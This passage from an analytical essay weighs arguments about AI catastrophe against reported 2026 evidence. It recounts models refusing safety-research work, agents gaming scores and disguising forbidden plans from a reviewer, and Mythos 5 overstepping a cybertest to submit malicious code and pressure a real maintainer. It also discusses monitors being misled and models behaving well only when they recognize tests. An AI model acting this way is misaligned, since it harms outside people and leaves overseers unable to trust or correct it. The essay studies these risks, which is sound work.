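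The comparison leaves out that people have long experience of colleagues who could have poisoned them and didn't, but no experience of AI systems that could have escaped all control and didn't. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss the good behaviour of present models entirely, because they cite blackmail and cheating by these models as support for their theory. Conservation of expected evidence implies that if seeing misbehaviour supports a theory, not seeing it must count at least a little against it.

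The two sides also disagree about how many attempts humanity gets. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can defeat humanity and a time after. They argue that people can test their methods only before that point, and that the methods must work on the first try after it. Barnett and colleagues expect a middle stage in which AI systems, like Microsoft, would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. During that stage, they argue, people can still find problems and fix them. This argument for premise C depends heavily on how long the stage lasts, and therefore on premise B. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 took about seven years, whereas Greenblatt's median for going from AI research parity to AI that beats top experts at almost everything is 1.75 years.

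### Low risk because of limited ability

Formal assessments of present models have mostly been reassuring. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a very low but not quite negligible risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Karnofsky, who wrote the report with three others, apparently lowered the top of his own range for AI risk about two months later.

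The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no confirmed sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to do the work.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe hidden misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. It gave four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, a review of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It thought the experiments and the training review made such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

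These four modest reasons could add up to a strong one if they were independent, but they may share a weakness. Anthropic also knows its earlier models largely through tests, and a model that recognizes tests could pass them all. The company listed this among its limitations, saying that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

METR, the research group that measures time horizons, reviewed this part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the company's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment confidently, and they doubted that its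 methods would have revealed a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

If a model is safe mainly because it is weak, its safety is little evidence of whether the next one will be aligned, and that safety disappears as models become more capable. A company that relies on its models being too weak to do serious harm therefore needs to know when this stops being true. Within a month of the review, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

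Better alignment tests would help, but their scores are hard to interpret. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has improved the models' aims or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She called the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and said even that was generous.

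### Putting AI to work on alignment

In 2022 Cotra hoped that fairly limited AI systems might speed up alignment research shortly before anyone built a dangerous one. Carlsmith later took up the same idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, which argues that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it quickly. He wants AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which would let people do everything they could have done alone, but much faster.

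In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers in an Anthropic programme, tested an easier version of this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. It then shared its score with the others and tried again.

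The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 40% to 70% counts as closing half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each problem and took the geometric mean of the improvements. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing just one. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

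The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

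The comparison favours the AI agents, because the humans couldn't see their results and try again, while each winning AI method was the best of about 150. The methods also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for such losses had too few questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so these methods passed.

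Another experiment came closer to what premise C requires, which is a weaker system helping to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought this version to an alignment score of 65%, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

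All of this requires a benchmark that measures the problem, and one may not exist for a failure that first appears in more advanced systems. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may show up only during days of independent work, so each attempt at a fix would take much longer than half an hour. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks.

The researchers also confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Chen and colleagues caught the cheating partly because they had objective scores and could read the agents' reasoning. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from May 2026, argues that without such checks, automated research could lead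 people to believe that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them, because they fail to notice errors in the research.

So Premise C holds up fairly well for present systems but is untested for ones that could evade supervision. It bears on Carlsmith's third premise, that aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The good behaviour of chatbots and the success of automated repairs are reasons to put that premise's probability somewhat below his 40%, but the repairs worked on failures that people could already see, and his premise is largely about hidden ones. Cotra's 2022 update anticipated the use of AI for safety research. Carlsmith's note from that year may reflect more pessimism about alignment, but he didn't say so.

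### The incidents of summer 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had gone beyond it and acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten such runs out of 122. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and had run Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards against hacking.

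In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of its task. But when it resumed work, it attacked in every run, even after 16 additions. Adding a note that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

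The model often defended its actions with bad arguments, and all the clearly invalid ones supported the conclusion that the target was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and they think the motive was probably to finish the task. This fits what Barnett and colleagues expected, which is that dangerous behaviour will look like an extreme form of familiar failures. That is not very reassuring, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on malice. He worried that power is useful for almost any objective, and here a model sought unauthorised access because it would help it complete a test.

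AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to carry out the attack | Main reason for stopping short in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
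| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at the bottom have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into difficulties or expected to, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more incidents, in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of the four happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the records of that test. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing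 else as serious.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that agents at OpenAI began escaping their restrictions in May and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. It criticizes the company for telling the public only at the end of July, and incompletely. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that these cases had different causes but shared the failure that nobody was monitoring the agents.

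The incidents are roughly what premise D predicts. Several warnings came in 2026 while, in METR's judgement, the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, contrary to Yudkowsky's old claim that no warning would come in time. They were also clear enough to change minds. Cotra reports that many researchers and some company leaders now want to slow AI development soon, partly because of the incidents. But people took weeks or months to notice some of the incidents, which could not serve as warnings until then.

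### Models that recognize a test

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI differ on the reason. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models more often realized their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, much less often than the newer models did.

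A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of the runs it takes to be ordinary work, and never in the share a that it recognizes as alignment tests. Then:

measured rate = (1 − a) × m

If the model recognizes nine tests out of ten, a measured rate of 1% means that it misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real. Normally, 300 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, but if the model recognized 270 of them as tests, the remaining 30 would only show that it is below about 10%.

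This is the worst case, because a model that notices a test may have behaved well even if it hadn't noticed. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 usually gave the right reasons for holding back, namely that the attack would be harmful or outside their task. That is some evidence for better training, but a model that knows it is being tested would also have reason to give those answers. AISI couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

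Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would never do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were made up, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. AISI advises against ignoring misbehaviour in such cases. Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real.

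Bad reasoning by a model also weakens the warnings companies get from automated monitors, which read what the model did and why. If the model has wrongly concluded that its target is fake, its reasoning gives the monitor an innocent explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents for this reason.

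The evidence up to 2026 supports premise D, but it is becoming less dependable. The newest models are the most likely to recognize a test, so a clean result now is weaker evidence than it was a year or two ago. In Carlsmith's argument, such warnings bear mainly on the fifth premise, that damage from power-seeking systems grows until humanity has permanently lost control. The fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage, and nothing so far has come close to that. None of the reasons Cotra gave in 2022 concerned models recognizing tests, but her comparison of humanity to a child hiring an adult to run a company had already described the basic problem of a candidate who behaves well only for the interview.

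### How companies and governments responded

The summer's incidents brought changes within weeks. AISI contained its own incident within about an hour of discovering it, improved its monitoring, and stopped allowing internet access by default in such tests. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents, where METR's president testified (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

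Outside scrutiny grew as well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and that it cannot veto what they publish about the risk. Cotra had seen little of this kind of checking in 2021, when she called the work of building alarms neglected.

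Competition limits how much the scrutiny can achieve. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's November assessment because the material could help other developers go faster. Cotra argues that such secrecy also slows safety work. Rivals find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy the methods.

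At the end of November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. The company would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and wait 14 days before using each new model for capabilities research. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

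The delay alone will probably do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and other developers are continuing their work. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Alibaba launched a new flagship model in China. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks well, or if it becomes easier to negotiate a joint slowdown as a result, which nobody has done yet.

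A government can slow all competing companies at once, which no single company can do. In June 2026, an American executive order set up a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that one exists in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

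This happened before AISI's incident, so it wasn't a response to it, but it shows that the US government can take a model off the market without a new law. However, a check before release may come too late for the danger moderate optimists need to worry about most. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that misaligned models were more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. Inside the company, they can work on their successors for months before being released.

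*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further, each setting up a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One, the SAFE AI Act, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three had become law by early December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. At the doubled pace that METR measured at Anthropic, AI would make about three years' worth of progress in that time.

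Premise E is weakened, even though developers and governments have done more than Cotra and Karnofsky, judging from the pandemic, feared they would. The response has to keep up with AI, which has sped up more than the response has. So far companies have delayed their work by weeks, mostly acting alone, and the government has relied on rules about release and on bills that may not pass. In 2022 Cotra moved her forecast dates earlier, which implied that institutions would have less time, but she didn't revise her view of how well they would use it.

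This also bears on Carlsmith's fifth premise. He gave it only 40% because he expected people to correct their course after serious failures. If slow responses raised that probability to 60% and his other numbers stayed the same, the risk would rise from just under 10% to about 15%, assuming companies can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so.
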